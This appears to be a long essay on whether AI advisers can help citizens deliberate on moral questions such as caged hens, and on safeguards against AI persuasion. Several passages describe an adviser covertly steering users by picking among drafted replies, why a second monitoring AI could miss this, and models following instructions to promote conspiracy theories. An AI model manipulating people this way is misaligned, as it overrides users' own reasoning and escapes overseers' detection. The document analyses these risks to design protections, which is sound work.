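An adviser that reports what a citizen's wiser self would think needs some account of what makes a self wiser. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), which criticizes idealizing subjectivism, the view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of that person would value. Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on people's idealized wishes depends on a similar idea. Idealizing subjectivism was roughly Carlsmith's own best guess, but he found three problems with it: indeterminacy, circularity and passivity.

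The simulated citizen is the clearest example of indeterminacy. Suppose the adviser simulates three versions of her, one after ten years of reading moral philosophy, one after ten years of working on farms, and one after ten years of travelling and talking to people. The first gives animal suffering a weight of 75, the second 35 and the third 55. All three are calm and thoughtful and know more than she does. The facts about her may not determine which of them is her idealized self.

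She could pick the one that a wiser version of her would pick, but she would need to know which version was wiser, so the reasoning is circular. It is also oddly passive, because it treats her values as something to look up, when she also has to decide what kind of person to be. Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever try to approximate the self they would become, because at some point they have to create it.

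AI can speed up only some parts of moral reflection. It can quickly correct people's mistakes about how to get what they already value. It can also run different processes of moral reflection. People can choose how much authority to give to each process and to different imagined versions of themselves, but a person who picks a process has already made part of the moral decision.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people have a reason to follow their idealized selves. If a man is about to drink a liquid that he would refuse if he knew it contained poison, he has a reason to refuse it now. By the same logic, if further reflection would make him care about wild animals, he has a reason to care about them now.

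But the man with the glass already wants to stay alive, so new information only helps him get what he wants. Carlsmith's view allows for this. The citizen whose rating would rise from 40 to 80 might be making the same kind of mistake, for example if she underestimates how much hens suffer. If she has the facts right and would just come to care more, the poison example gives her no reason to follow the version of herself who does.

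Carlsmith allows that strong empirical assumptions could rescue idealizing subjectivism. Suppose that philosophy, farm work and travel all led the citizen to about 60. Then it would hardly matter which version of herself she followed, and an AI that simulated thousands of routes could show her this in a day. But the result would be convincing only if the simulations were independent. Qiu and colleagues' simulated agents were not, because they all ran on the same model.

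### If there are moral facts

Torges and Carlsmith both rely on the idea that people's values are at least partly up to them. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes a non-naturalist version of realism, on which the truth of these claims depends on facts beyond our best scientific picture of the world. If realism is right, how much a hen's suffering matters is something to find out. Much of what Torges calls "becoming" would then be learning, which AI could speed up.

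In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker quotes MacAskill's early hope that, if there is a correct moral view, very well-informed people with a vast amount of time, and perhaps enhanced intelligence, would converge on it. Stocker points out that whether humans should enhance themselves is one of the main questions a long reflection would investigate, so people who enhanced themselves first would have answered it before they started. A similar problem arises when a country gives its citizens an AI adviser, because it has already decided that AI should take part in moral decisions.

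Torges accepts that AI could speed up moral reflection if moral realism is true, but he thinks a gap would remain between learning a moral fact and caring about it. People might find a moral truth alien or even abhorrent, and they would have to want to overcome that reaction. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that this would stop many people, because those who believe in moral facts usually want to do what is right, whatever it turns out to be. That may be true of philosophers, but a farmer who believes in right and wrong may care about his animals, his children and keeping his word, and not particularly want to act on a proof that something else matters more.

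Realism also makes it more important to be able to tell moral discoveries from persuasive mistakes. Even if an AI found the correct weight for animal suffering, the citizens would still need a way to check that it was correct.

### Forty claims an hour

Suppose a citizen hears 40 claims an hour from her adviser and has time to check four. She takes the other 36 on trust. AI can make claims faster than this. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it made nearly 40 checkable claims in 15 minutes.

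If two of the 40 claims are false and she picks four at random, the chance that she finds neither is (36 × 35) / (40 × 39), or 81 per cent. So she will probably end the hour with four confirmed claims and more trust in the adviser than before. Even if eight of the claims are false, the chance that she finds none of them is 39 per cent.

Citizens could share the work of checking an AI adviser's factual claims. Ten people who heard the same 40 claims could check four each. This doesn't work for a moral claim, such as that pain matters equally whatever kind of animal feels it, because no one can look up the answer. A citizen can test the claim against the objections she knows of and her other judgements. But the adviser may have supplied those objections and already changed those judgements, so even a thousand citizens could test the claim this way and all make the same mistake.

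An AI can prove that three moral principles can't all be true, and a person or a simple program can check the proof line by line. But the proof doesn't show which principle to give up, which is usually what people disagree about.

The lack of an answer key also affects how developers would build a moral adviser. An obvious method is to have an AI write philosophical arguments, ask professional philosophers to grade them, and train the AI on the grades. But an argument can earn a high grade because it is correct or because the philosophers missed its flaw, and the training would reward both. A developer could penalize the AI whenever it convinced the judges of something provably false, but that would not solve the problem of flawed arguments that no one can prove wrong.

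An AI that honestly tries to help might still lead a whole society to a wrong conclusion, without anyone intending to deceive, because it is more persuasive than it is wise. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the bigger risks from persuasive technology may arise when developers have solved alignment in this narrow sense but people aren't philosophically competent enough to protect their own reflection. The post still puts the threat from persuasion at perhaps a tenth the size of the more standard threat from misaligned AI.

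The post also describes how such an adviser could win people's trust. An assistant gives a woman good advice about her daily life, where she can see whether it was right. She comes to think it knows more than her friends, so she also relies on it where she can't check. This is sensible if an assistant that is right about trains and tax returns is also likely to be right about hens, but she has no evidence that it is. The post adds that a persuader doesn't need to change anyone's mind permanently if people come back for more advice before the effect wears off. Political persuasion mostly fades within months, but that is less reassuring when people consult an adviser every day.

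### Using AI to check AI

A citizen who can't check her AI adviser might ask another AI to do it. Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who writes about AI and philosophy, doubts this would work. He imagines an ordinary-looking conversation about ethics in which one person's AI chooses every message to lead the other person to a particular conclusion.

An adviser's choice among replies could be hard to detect, because a neutral adviser might have sent any one of them. Suppose an adviser drafts ten natural replies to each of a citizen's questions, and each draft would move her rating up or down by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of half a point. If the adviser always sends the draft that raises her rating most, each reply raises it by about 0.77 points on average, and 20 replies raise it by about 15. If it chose drafts at random, 20 replies would typically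 move her rating by only about 2 points in either direction.

One answer to Dai is that a second AI, as capable as the first, could work out what the first AI knows. It would notice that reply after reply raised the citizen's rating, and warn her. This seems right, but good reasons would also raise her rating if animals deserve more weight than she gives them. The second AI sees only the replies the adviser sent, not the nine drafts it rejected each time. To distinguish manipulation from a run of good arguments, it would have to know how far good arguments ought to move her, which depends on the answer to the moral question.

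Dai also worries that such a filter would work against honest people. If everyone's AI learned what their friends normally believe and flagged unexpected changes of mind, a woman who had just realized something important about hens would be treated by her friends' filters as a victim of manipulation. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters let through, and they might have blocked an early abolitionist.

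### The case for handing moral decisions to AI

People might do better to trust an AI's moral reasoning than their own, even if they can't check it. Bentham's Bulldog argues that humanity should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on morality and change their values in response to good arguments.

Like MacAskill, Bentham's Bulldog argues that our society is probably making moral errors, since past societies did. Most people have never thought about the suffering of wild animals, even though almost all animals that can feel are wild. Developers can try to make AIs honest and compassionate, whereas evolution did not design humans to be good. AIs could also become much more intelligent than people and decide faster, which would matter if new technologies arrived every week. If Claude, Anthropic's AI model, were coherent enough for the job, Bentham's Bulldog would already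 prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

This last comparison is a serious challenge to anyone who wants people to deliberate slowly. Without an AI's moral reasoning, a question is more often settled by a few tired politicians who spent an afternoon on it than by 10,000 years of careful debate. People who refuse AI help will also still face persuasion from lobbyists, preachers and other people's AIs. According to *Risks from AI persuasion*, ideologies succeed partly because they push their followers hard to convert others. Bentham's Bulldog likewise expects that if values drift for long enough, the ones that spread best will prevail.

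Delay can also do harm. Hens go on suffering in cages while the citizens deliberate if the strict law is right, but waiting spares farmers a mistake if it is wrong. The harm of delay therefore depends on the answer the citizens are still looking for. But someone who thinks current practice is probably a grave moral error has a strong reason to hurry.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks a lot depends on getting moral theory right. For example, totalism ranks populations by their total welfare, while critical-level theories count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some level, say 5.

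| Population | Total welfare | Value with a critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people with welfare of 50 each | 50,000 | 45,000 |
| 100,000 people with welfare of 1 each | 100,000 | −400,000 |

Totalists prefer the second population, which is a disaster under the other theory. A civilization with the resources of whole galaxies could lose nearly all its potential value, or do enormous harm, if it picked the wrong theory. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable theories would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the best world. They expect a world without moral guidance if humans keep control, and guess that it would have less than 10 per cent of the compromise world's value.

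On these guesses, the unguided world is worth under 1 per cent of the best one. If a failed handover led to a worthless world, handing over would be the better bet whenever it had more than a 1 per cent chance of reaching the best world. But if failure led to a world as bad as the best one is good, the chance would have to be above about 50 per cent. The case for handing over therefore depends heavily on whether a powerful, morally mistaken AI would waste the future or fill it with something terrible. The population table suggests that the second is possible.

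Bentham's Bulldog sets strict conditions for handing decisions to AIs. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other goals. The AIs should be excellent philosophers, have stable preferences that they revise only for good reasons, and have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. Humans could also keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of space. If there are no moral facts, the AIs would act on a compromise in which each moral theory had as many votes as ideally reflective humans would give it. Carlsmith's problem applies here too, because the votes would depend on which version of ideal reflection the AIs used to predict them.

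### Testing an AI's philosophy

The condition that AIs be excellent philosophers needs testing. In a companion piece, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60 per cent that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. One reason for optimism is that philosophy needs few experiments, so AI could advance it quickly. Another is that evolution didn't select people for skill at philosophy, yet they seem to have learned some.

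One of the two ways Bentham's Bulldog describes to improve AIs' philosophical reasoning is an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning and the best of these AIs grade the next generation, and so on. The method relies on the fact that people can often recognize better philosophy than they could write. But errors can build up. If each generation had a 90 per cent chance of recognizing real improvement in the next, the chance of getting through ten generations without a mistake would be about 35 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that the ladder might never converge, because an ideal follower of Kant might reason exactly as well as an ideal utilitarian.

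The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several AIs to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. Developers would test them on questions with known answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put moral questions to the one that did best. This is the best available answer to the problem of checking, because it tests the method of reasoning when nobody can test the conclusion. Its weakness is that two AIs could predict the weather equally well but have opposite moral intuitions about hens, and the test would not favour either. If the right moral answer depends on starting with the right intuitions, a good method of reasoning won't supply them.

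Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several methods and trusting the answers they agree on. Agreement would be some evidence, but less than it seems if the AIs share errors, as the models in Spiro's study did.

### MacAskill and Dai on buying time

If AI can't yet be trusted to answer moral questions and people need time to answer them, one response is to slow AI down. MacAskill and Dai have publicly debated how much time would be enough. Dai thinks at least one of the major risks from AI will probably remain unsolved without a pause of perhaps several decades. Defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and why it works. Judging by related fields, he thinks this could take decades at least.

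MacAskill also wants to slow the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, but he expects extra time to bring quickly diminishing benefits. If the total benefit grows no faster than the logarithm of the time available, extending the period from six months to a year helps at least as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve.

Dai replies that success may require solving several problems at once. He compares f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10), the chance of solving one problem, with f(x)⁴, the chance of solving four such problems if they are independent. If x is the length of a pause in years, the results are as follows.

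| Length of pause | One problem solved | All four solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

For a single problem, each extra decade adds half as much to the chance of success as the one before. For four problems, the second decade adds slightly more than the first to the chance of solving them all. Going from six months to a year raises that chance by only about one percentage point, while going from ten years to twenty raises it by 27 points. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real curve, but it shows that the disagreement depends partly on how many separate problems have to be solved. Dai adds that a long pause might allow people to enhance human intelligence, and that a society might need to pass some threshold of understanding before it could make good decisions about AI.

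MacAskill gives his other answer in *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, which he wrote up after replying to Dai. A country leading in AI could pause for one month, which is politically much easier than pausing for decades. By the end of the month, its leaders might see that they needed another, and then several more. If each pause were twice as long as the last, the seventeenth would end almost 11,000 years after the first began. Forethought applies the same idea to a constitution for the world after advanced AI. Delegates from every country might draft it in a month and agree to renegotiate it a year later.

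The two also disagree about using AI in the meantime. MacAskill wants to prepare AI to work on these problems as early as possible, and to have decision-makers listen to the results. He would also try to stop people from building partisan advisers that only reinforce their existing views. Dai thinks this plan could backfire, because people have only their own judgement to assess progress in philosophy, and it may be easier for an AI to exploit that judgement than to make real progress. He asks what should happen if leaders can't trust the AI's results, or shouldn't. If a pause proved impossible, though, he would want AI advice on strategy, including on which questions to ask. He also thinks AI might speed up philosophy more than science because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments.

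MacAskill counts it as an advantage of bootstrapping that leaders would decide how long to pause with the help of much more advanced AI advice. Dai's worry points to a weakness here. If the advice is persuasive but mistaken, leaders may feel at the end of the first month that they have found the answer, and vote against a second month before they have thought enough.

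## Safeguards for people who deliberate with AI

People who rely on a persuasive adviser, such as leaders deciding whether to deliberate for another month or citizens deciding how to vote, can't easily tell how far it has steered them. Some safeguards change how the adviser talks, others change the procedure around the conversation, and company rules and laws limit what an adviser may do to anyone. Most block one route to AI-authored reflection but leave another open. For example, if an adviser never gives a verdict, people can't defer to it, but it still chooses the questions they consider.

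### Advisers that ask questions

*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes an adviser of this kind after rejecting the idea that machines should make moral decisions for people. In one example, Geoff grew up eating mussels and sees nothing wrong with it. On an island, he finds an unknown species that looks like mussels. Lara and Deckers expect a computer to advise him to treat the animals like mussels, because it can only apply criteria that somebody fixed in advance. But Geoff might change his mind if one of the animals spoke to him before he boiled it.

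Today's language models would probably notice a talking mussel, so this argument looks weaker than it did in 2019. Another of their objections, that moral progress needs people who disagree, has held up better. If everyone in the nineteenth century had obeyed a moral machine, it could have preserved the views of the time on slavery and women.

Their alternative uses the method of Socrates, who questioned people until they found the flaws in their own definitions. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara calls the assistant SocrAI. It would question the user continuously, so that she learns to check her moral beliefs for factual, conceptual, logical and ethical rigour. According to *AI Moral Enhancement*, it would also supply evidence, remind her of her limitations and advise her on how to carry out her decisions. It might ask a citizen at the assembly what she means by suffering,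 or whether she would accept the same cage for a dog.

An assistant that asks questions and offers no verdict gives users nothing to defer to, but its questions can still persuade them or frame the issue. If a user is judging whether hens should be kept in cages, "Would you accept the same cage for a dog?" pushes her against cages, and "Would you ask a poor family to pay a third more for eggs?" pushes her towards allowing them, though both are fair questions. Lara and Deckers also want their assistant to check whether a judgement is ethically plausible, which requires some view of ethics.

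The closest thing to a test is discouraging, because the AI "thinking partners" in Rahman and colleagues' experiment temporarily shifted people's priorities without recommending anything. SocrAI itself remained a proposal. According to an undated interview in Nautilus, some companies had contacted Lara, but none had developed it commercially.

An organizer could find a bias in the questions that no single citizen would notice. Suppose the adviser asks each of 1,000 citizens 20 questions. A fair adviser would press for more weight and for less weight equally often. If 52 per cent of the questions press for more, the average citizen hears 10.4 of one kind and 9.6 of the other, which looks balanced. Across all 20,000 questions, the count is 400 above an even split, while chance alone would typically put it about 71 away. Real questions are not independent, so chance would produce larger gaps.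 The count would also miss an adviser that asked equal numbers of both kinds but made one kind sharper.

### An opponent on request

A different design gives people an open opponent. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, built a prototype called CONSIDER for disputes such as abortion, immigration and war, in which people's views are part of their identity and no middle position may exist. It has five stages:

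1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question, such as whether a particular action in a particular war was justified.
2. An AI asks for her core belief, her reasons and how strongly she holds it. It writes a summary, which she confirms or corrects.
3. A separate AI uses the summary to write a profile of an opponent, with core values, commitments the opponent would never give up, and a main reason for rejecting her view.
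4. Another AI argues with her from that profile. It also asks questions and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values.
5. Further AIs analyse the transcript. They list points of agreement and disagreement, assess how far she acknowledged uncertainty, and show which moral concerns came up most.

The third stage exists because chatbots tend to agree with people. If the same AI improvised the opposing view, that view would gradually take on the user's wording and assumptions. A fixed profile helps prevent this.

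Hohnen-Ford and colleagues base their aim on John Stuart Mill's argument that an opposing view may be true, may be partly true, or may be wholly false and still help people understand why they believe what they do. People can gain these benefits without changing sides, so the researchers criticize experiments that count a move towards the middle of a scale as success. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale may have reconsidered her view, but she may also have been tired or have deferred to the AI.

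In the assembly, CONSIDER would mainly block flattery and hidden persuasion, because each citizen knows that the AI is arguing against her. Knowing this is only a partial defence, since warnings failed with both conspiracy theories and writing assistants. But because the AI opposes each citizen's own view, it can't push the whole assembly in one direction. Suppose 600 citizens rate animal suffering at 30 and 400 rate it at 70, and the conversation moves everyone 10 points towards the other side. The average rises only from 46 to 48, but the gap between the groups falls from 40 points to 20. A safeguard against pushing everyone the same way could therefore cause homogenization.

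CONSIDER has no results from ordinary users. Sixteen experts tried it at a seminar in February 2026 and discussed what might go wrong. People might come to prefer arguing with a machine, which has no social consequences, to arguing with their neighbours. They might treat the conversation as a contest to win, or hold their views more firmly after those views are challenged. In the Michigan experiment, people who read a challenge to their reasoning stayed about as confident as before, which suggests that one challenge may do little to raise or lower confidence.

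The second stage may be the weakest. When an AI summarizes a citizen's beliefs over many sessions, she may start describing them in its words without noticing. Asking her to confirm the summary is a partial check. Language models also have moral and political biases, so the opponents might all represent a narrow range of theories. The prototype can't search for evidence, and its designers have limited control over it because it relies entirely on written instructions to a Llama 3 model.

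### Slower, shorter and less certain

Other safeguards keep the AI's role as adviser but change how it advises. The best tested is an instruction to use only accurate claims. This blocks persuasion by invented evidence, but the conspiracy experiments showed that an AI can still persuade people with a misleading selection of true claims.

Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, examine the other settings that developers can adjust. The team, mostly psychiatrists and psychologists at King's College London, began with reports of people who developed fixed false beliefs during long exchanges with chatbots. They treat whatever a chatbot tells a user as testimony, whose effect on her belief depends on how much weight she gives it relative to her existing view. In terms of the pull model, she moves a fraction w = q / (p + q) of the way towards the adviser's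 position, where p is the weight she gives her own view and q the weight she gives the adviser. Suppose her rating is 40, the adviser favours 70 and p is 4. If q is 1, she moves to 46. If a warm manner and a good memory of her life raise q to 2, the same arguments move her to 50. The table shows four settings that might keep q low.

| Setting | Safer choice | Effect that Morrin and colleagues expect |
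|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keep less of earlier conversations | Themes don't build up into a story that feels more and more true |
| Pace | Reply more slowly | The user has time to ask other people and notice discrepancies |
| Length | Write shorter replies | Each reply persuades less, and the user has more chances to steer |
| Manner | Challenge the user and admit doubt | Her conviction grows more slowly |

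Morrin and colleagues present these effects as hypotheses, though other research supports some of them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Morrin and colleagues cite a study in which longer answers made people more confident even when the extra text was no more accurate, and another in which moderate expressions of uncertainty tended to produce the most appropriate trust.

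*In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* describes three older experiments that show when stated uncertainty helps. When people knew only an AI's reputation, they overrated its reliability compared with a human's. When each answer came with an estimate of how likely it was to be right, people who knew little themselves followed only the most confident answers. In the last experiment, where the estimates matched the AI's real accuracy, people also followed its moderately confident answers and no longer overrated it.

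This success depended on estimates that somebody could check. An adviser that claims to be 70 per cent sure that pain matters equally in all animals has no record showing that such claims are right 70 per cent of the time. Admitting doubt might even make it more persuasive, if citizens see this as a sign of honesty and trust the rest of its case more.

A company that wants people to talk for longer would choose the opposite settings, with fast replies, a long memory and a warm voice. Morrin and colleagues expect that an AI can challenge users carefully without making them much less satisfied. That would help if true, because few companies will keep a safeguard that drives customers away. They also suggest recording every major change of settings as an experiment on the population, so that researchers can look for later shifts in how people write and what they believe.

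### Present values or better ones

An adviser that gets to know its user must decide which version of her to serve. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. He imagines an adviser that models both the person its user is and the person she wants to be, and gives whatever advice seems most likely to bring her closer to the second.

A citizen might tell her AI adviser in January that she wants to become a vegetarian, then say in March, when it reminds her, that she doesn't really care about animals. The adviser may have misunderstood her in January, she may have changed her mind, or she may still hold the value but find it hard to live by and be talking herself out of it. An adviser that always sticks to what she said in January ("drops anchor") could trap her in values she has outgrown, while one that always accepts her latest statement ("chases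 the horizon") would approve every excuse.

Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. By default, the adviser supports the values the user has endorsed on reflection. It may question a change in those values, and it demands more explanation when the change is sudden, large and poorly motivated than when it is small and clearly motivated. It must also explain its own doubts, and it can't veto the user's decision. This is meant to stop the adviser from hijacking the user's values, since no change goes through unless she takes part in the reasoning.

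The rule lets gradual change through too easily. An adviser that picks its replies to favour a strict law might move a citizen by less than a point each time, with a good reason each time, so she would never have to defend the whole move from 40 to 60. A citizen who went straight from 40 to 60 after watching a lorry of hens arrive at a slaughterhouse would face more questions, although Lang accepts that such experiences can justify a radical change. A better rule would compare a citizen's current view with the one she recorded at the start, as well as with last week's.

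Even a record from the start may be unreliable because, as *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* points out, people's values often change, and people often don't recognize or state the values they hold. Lang also thinks his adviser would have to be competent in every area of philosophy. His proposal is theoretical, and it depends on testing an AI's philosophical judgement, which is still an unsolved problem.

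### Rules for the process

Safeguards inside the conversation work only if the AI adviser behaves as its designers intended. Rules for the deliberation process can still help when it doesn't, but they are mostly untested as protections for people who use AI this way. Researchers have used advance records, random assignment and comparison groups to measure an AI's influence, so there is good reason to think these methods can detect it. Follow-up surveys give indirect evidence for waiting periods. There is no direct evidence yet on human-only sessions after contact with an AI, panels of opposing advisers in an assembly, or review clauses for decisions made with AI advice.

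**Recording views first.** Before meeting any adviser, each citizen could write down her rating, how sure she is and her main reasons. A yes-or-no vote would not be enough. According to *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people's confidence may shift toward an AI's suggestion while their final choice stays the same, and some people move away from the suggestion. Someone whose rating of the strict law rises from 55 on Saturday to 85 on Sunday has changed her view a great deal, even if she supports the law on both days. A record does not itself prevent persuasion, but without one she would have to rely on her memory, and most people in Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment thought the advice had made no difference to them. One drawback may be that people feel bound to a view once they have written it down.

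Waiting and then voting again protects against persuasion that fades. In Britain, about 40 per cent of the effect of political conversations remained after a month. About 75 per cent of the change in moral inclinations remained after two weeks. If the fading continues at a constant rate, which nobody has shown, the effect would halve every 23 days in the first case and every 34 days in the second. A six-point shift would then take two to three months to shrink to one point.

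| Time since the conversation | What remains of a 6-point shift | Support for the strict law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 points | 58% |
| 4 weeks | 2.6 to 3.4 points | 51 to 53% |
| 12 weeks | 0.5 to 1.1 points | 47 to 48% |

Support was 46 per cent before the conversation, so a four-week wait would still leave a majority that the adviser had created. A cooling-off period based on experience with human influence could be far too short. The effect of social conformity typically fades within about three days, according to research cited in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Good arguments also fade from memory, so however long the wait, a citizen who returns to 48 may have lost the adviser's influence or forgotten what she learned.

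**Sessions without AI.** Talking only with other people should reduce deference to the AI and restore some of the disagreement that is lost when everyone consults the same one, since people argue more with one another than with an AI. But participants who have already consulted the same AI may simply repeat its arguments to one another and mistake this for agreement. At least one session without AI should therefore take place before participants consult the AI.

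Giving people several AI advisers with different commitments, such as one that reasons from rules and one that reasons from outcomes, prevents everyone from being pushed toward the same moral view. Choosing models from different companies isn't enough, because their errors overlap so much. The advisers need different instructions, and citizens should know what these are. Citizens should also meet the advisers in random order, in case they follow whichever they heard last, as the military cadets may have done. The panel still fails when all its members leave out the same thing, as models often do with arguments drawn from particular people's lives, and whoever picks the panel decides which moral theories are represented. A panel of two may also make a weak case look as respectable as a strong one.

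An organizer can't remove framing from a question, but she can measure its effect by randomly assigning half the citizens to one wording and half to another. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of 20 points, chance would typically produce a gap of about 1.3 points between the averages, so a gap of 6 would be hard to attribute to chance. If the gap is large, parliament should see both results, because averaging them would not remove the framing. This method detects only the effects of framings that the organizer thought to vary.

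Some citizens could deliberate without the AI adviser, as a control group. In the experiment described in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a control group judged 18 moral dilemmas with no pressure from people or an AI, and the researchers compared its answers with those of groups that did face such pressure. *DeliberationBench* applies a similar idea to human polls. In an assembly, comparing the two groups would detect a shared lean whatever its cause, intended or not. It wouldn't show which group was right, since a large difference might mean that the AI supplied a fact the human experts had missed.

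**Reversible decisions.** A law that expires after three years unless a new assembly renews it limits the harm from AI persuasion, including persuasion by means nobody has thought of. MacAskill's plan for delegates to renegotiate a constitution after a year works in the same way. But when a law on hen cages expires, farmers who pulled down their sheds still have to pay to rebuild them, and hens that lived in cages for three years can't get those years back. The second assembly may also confirm the first one's mistake if it consults the same AI adviser.

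### What developers promise

Citizens who consult an AI at home have no organizer, so they depend on its developer. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that developers should look at how a system persuades as well as at whether the result is harmful. They list several measures:

- testing and monitoring
- instructions that tell a model not to manipulate
- instructions that have a model flag manipulation
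- classifiers trained for that task
- further training on human feedback
- interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a model

Some automation is unavoidable because nobody could read all the conversations. These measures work best against techniques that leave traces in the text, such as shaming a user or misrepresenting a fact. An honest but one-sided choice of arguments is much harder to detect.

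OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, addresses that problem more directly. Under the 2025 versions, models should not steer users to advance the models' own agenda, including through selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. On contested questions, models should by default describe the significant views fairly.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closest to the concerns of the long reflection. It says Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, be wary of promoting its own views, and protect users' ability to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. As in the argument about shared leanings, one reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing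 the same.

These rules mostly govern what a model does on its own initiative. A model can still write a persuasive essay for someone who asks for one without lying, and a debating coach needs an AI that will argue one side. Problems arise when the person instructing the model is not the person reading its arguments. When Costello and colleagues told models to promote conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the month after the constitution, tried to do so in 97 per cent of conversations, Grok 4 in 94 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro in 88 per cent. GPT-5.2 complied far less often, so a developer can make a model refuse. But while refusal suits conspiracy theories, it would be a strange rule for moral questions, where people need to hear the case for several answers.

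In addition to its rules of conduct, Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it added in September 2025 to its Frontier Safety Framework, a list of capabilities that call for extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and severe, large-scale harm could reasonably result. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks in its own framework and left the matter to its other policies. A threshold like DeepMind's guards against propaganda campaigns, but an adviser that moved 1,000 citizens by six points would probably fall well below it. The framework also concerns misuse, whereas the assembly's organizers may have good intentions.

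### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act goes further than company promises, because it has the force of law. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its ban on manipulation covers selling, supplying or using an AI system when all of the following are true:

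1. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The way this happens causes significant harm to them, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

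A separate clause bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but the technique need not be deceptive.

Ordinary moral advice probably falls outside the ban. An adviser that openly gives reasons isn't using a subliminal or deceptive technique, and good reasons improve a person's ability to make an informed decision. The advice will often meet the third condition, since people ask for advice because it may change what they do, but most moral advice doesn't lead to significant harm.

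The ban is harder to apply to hidden persuasion. The ethics coach in Hong Kong claimed to be neutral while it had secret instructions, which a court might well call deceptive. But a student who rates a manager's favouritism half a point less immoral has not suffered significant harm, and neither has anyone else. If an assembly's adviser had secret instructions to argue for a strict law and the law passed, farmers could lose their livelihoods. A court would then have to decide whether the adviser or parliament caused that harm. The ban fits better when a conversation leads directly to harm, as when a chatbot uses false claims to persuade a user to give away her savings.

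The fourth condition is the main reason the law offers so little protection here. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many philosophers think manipulation wrongs people even if it has no bad consequences, because it fails to respect their autonomy. A citizen who learns that an adviser secretly chose her view for her may feel wronged in this way, but she would probably have no claim under Article 5 unless she could show some further harm.

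### A plan for the 1,000 citizens

The government that replaced a year of meetings with a weekend could use most of these safeguards together. For example, it could set aside 200 citizens, chosen by lot, to deliberate without AI.

| Stage | What happens | Hours for each citizen |
|---|---|---|
| First weekend | Everyone records a rating, how sure she is and her reasons. Farmers, vets and campaigners then give evidence, and citizens discuss it without AI. | 14 |
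| Second weekend | 800 citizens talk with two openly opposed advisers, in random order and with random wording. The other 200 spend the same time with human experts. All check claims, talk without AI and hold a trial vote. | 14 |
| Next 12 weeks | No meetings. The organizers switch the advisers off. | 0 |
| Final day | The organizers show how ratings differed by wording, by order and between the groups. Citizens discuss the differences and hold the binding vote. | 7 |

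The law would expire after three years without a new vote.

Each citizen spends 35 hours instead of 14, which adds 21,000 hours across the assembly. The process takes about 13 weeks instead of two days, a quarter of the full year that the original plan would have taken. The 12-week wait causes nearly all the delay, while the meetings account for most of the organizers' extra work.

Several of the safeguards make one another easier to apply. If the advisers write as briefly as a human debater, together they make about 24 checkable claims to each citizen, going by Hackenburg and colleagues' figures. Ten citizens who split the list, each checking four claims an hour, can finish in under 40 minutes. At full speed, the advisers would make about 74 claims, and the same check would take nearly two hours. The comparison group is also large enough to reveal a lean that both advisers share. With a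 spread of 20 points, chance would typically produce a gap of about 1.6 points between 800 citizens and 200, so a shared lean of six points should be easy to see.

The plan can't keep AI out of the comparison group. An estimated 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, and some of the 200 will ask it about hens on the Saturday night. If they do, the two groups will look more alike than they otherwise would, and the organizers may wrongly conclude that the advisers had no effect. Asking all the citizens what they used at home would help a little. Home use also weakens the 12-week wait, because a chatbot's influence has no time to fade if a citizen keeps consulting it.

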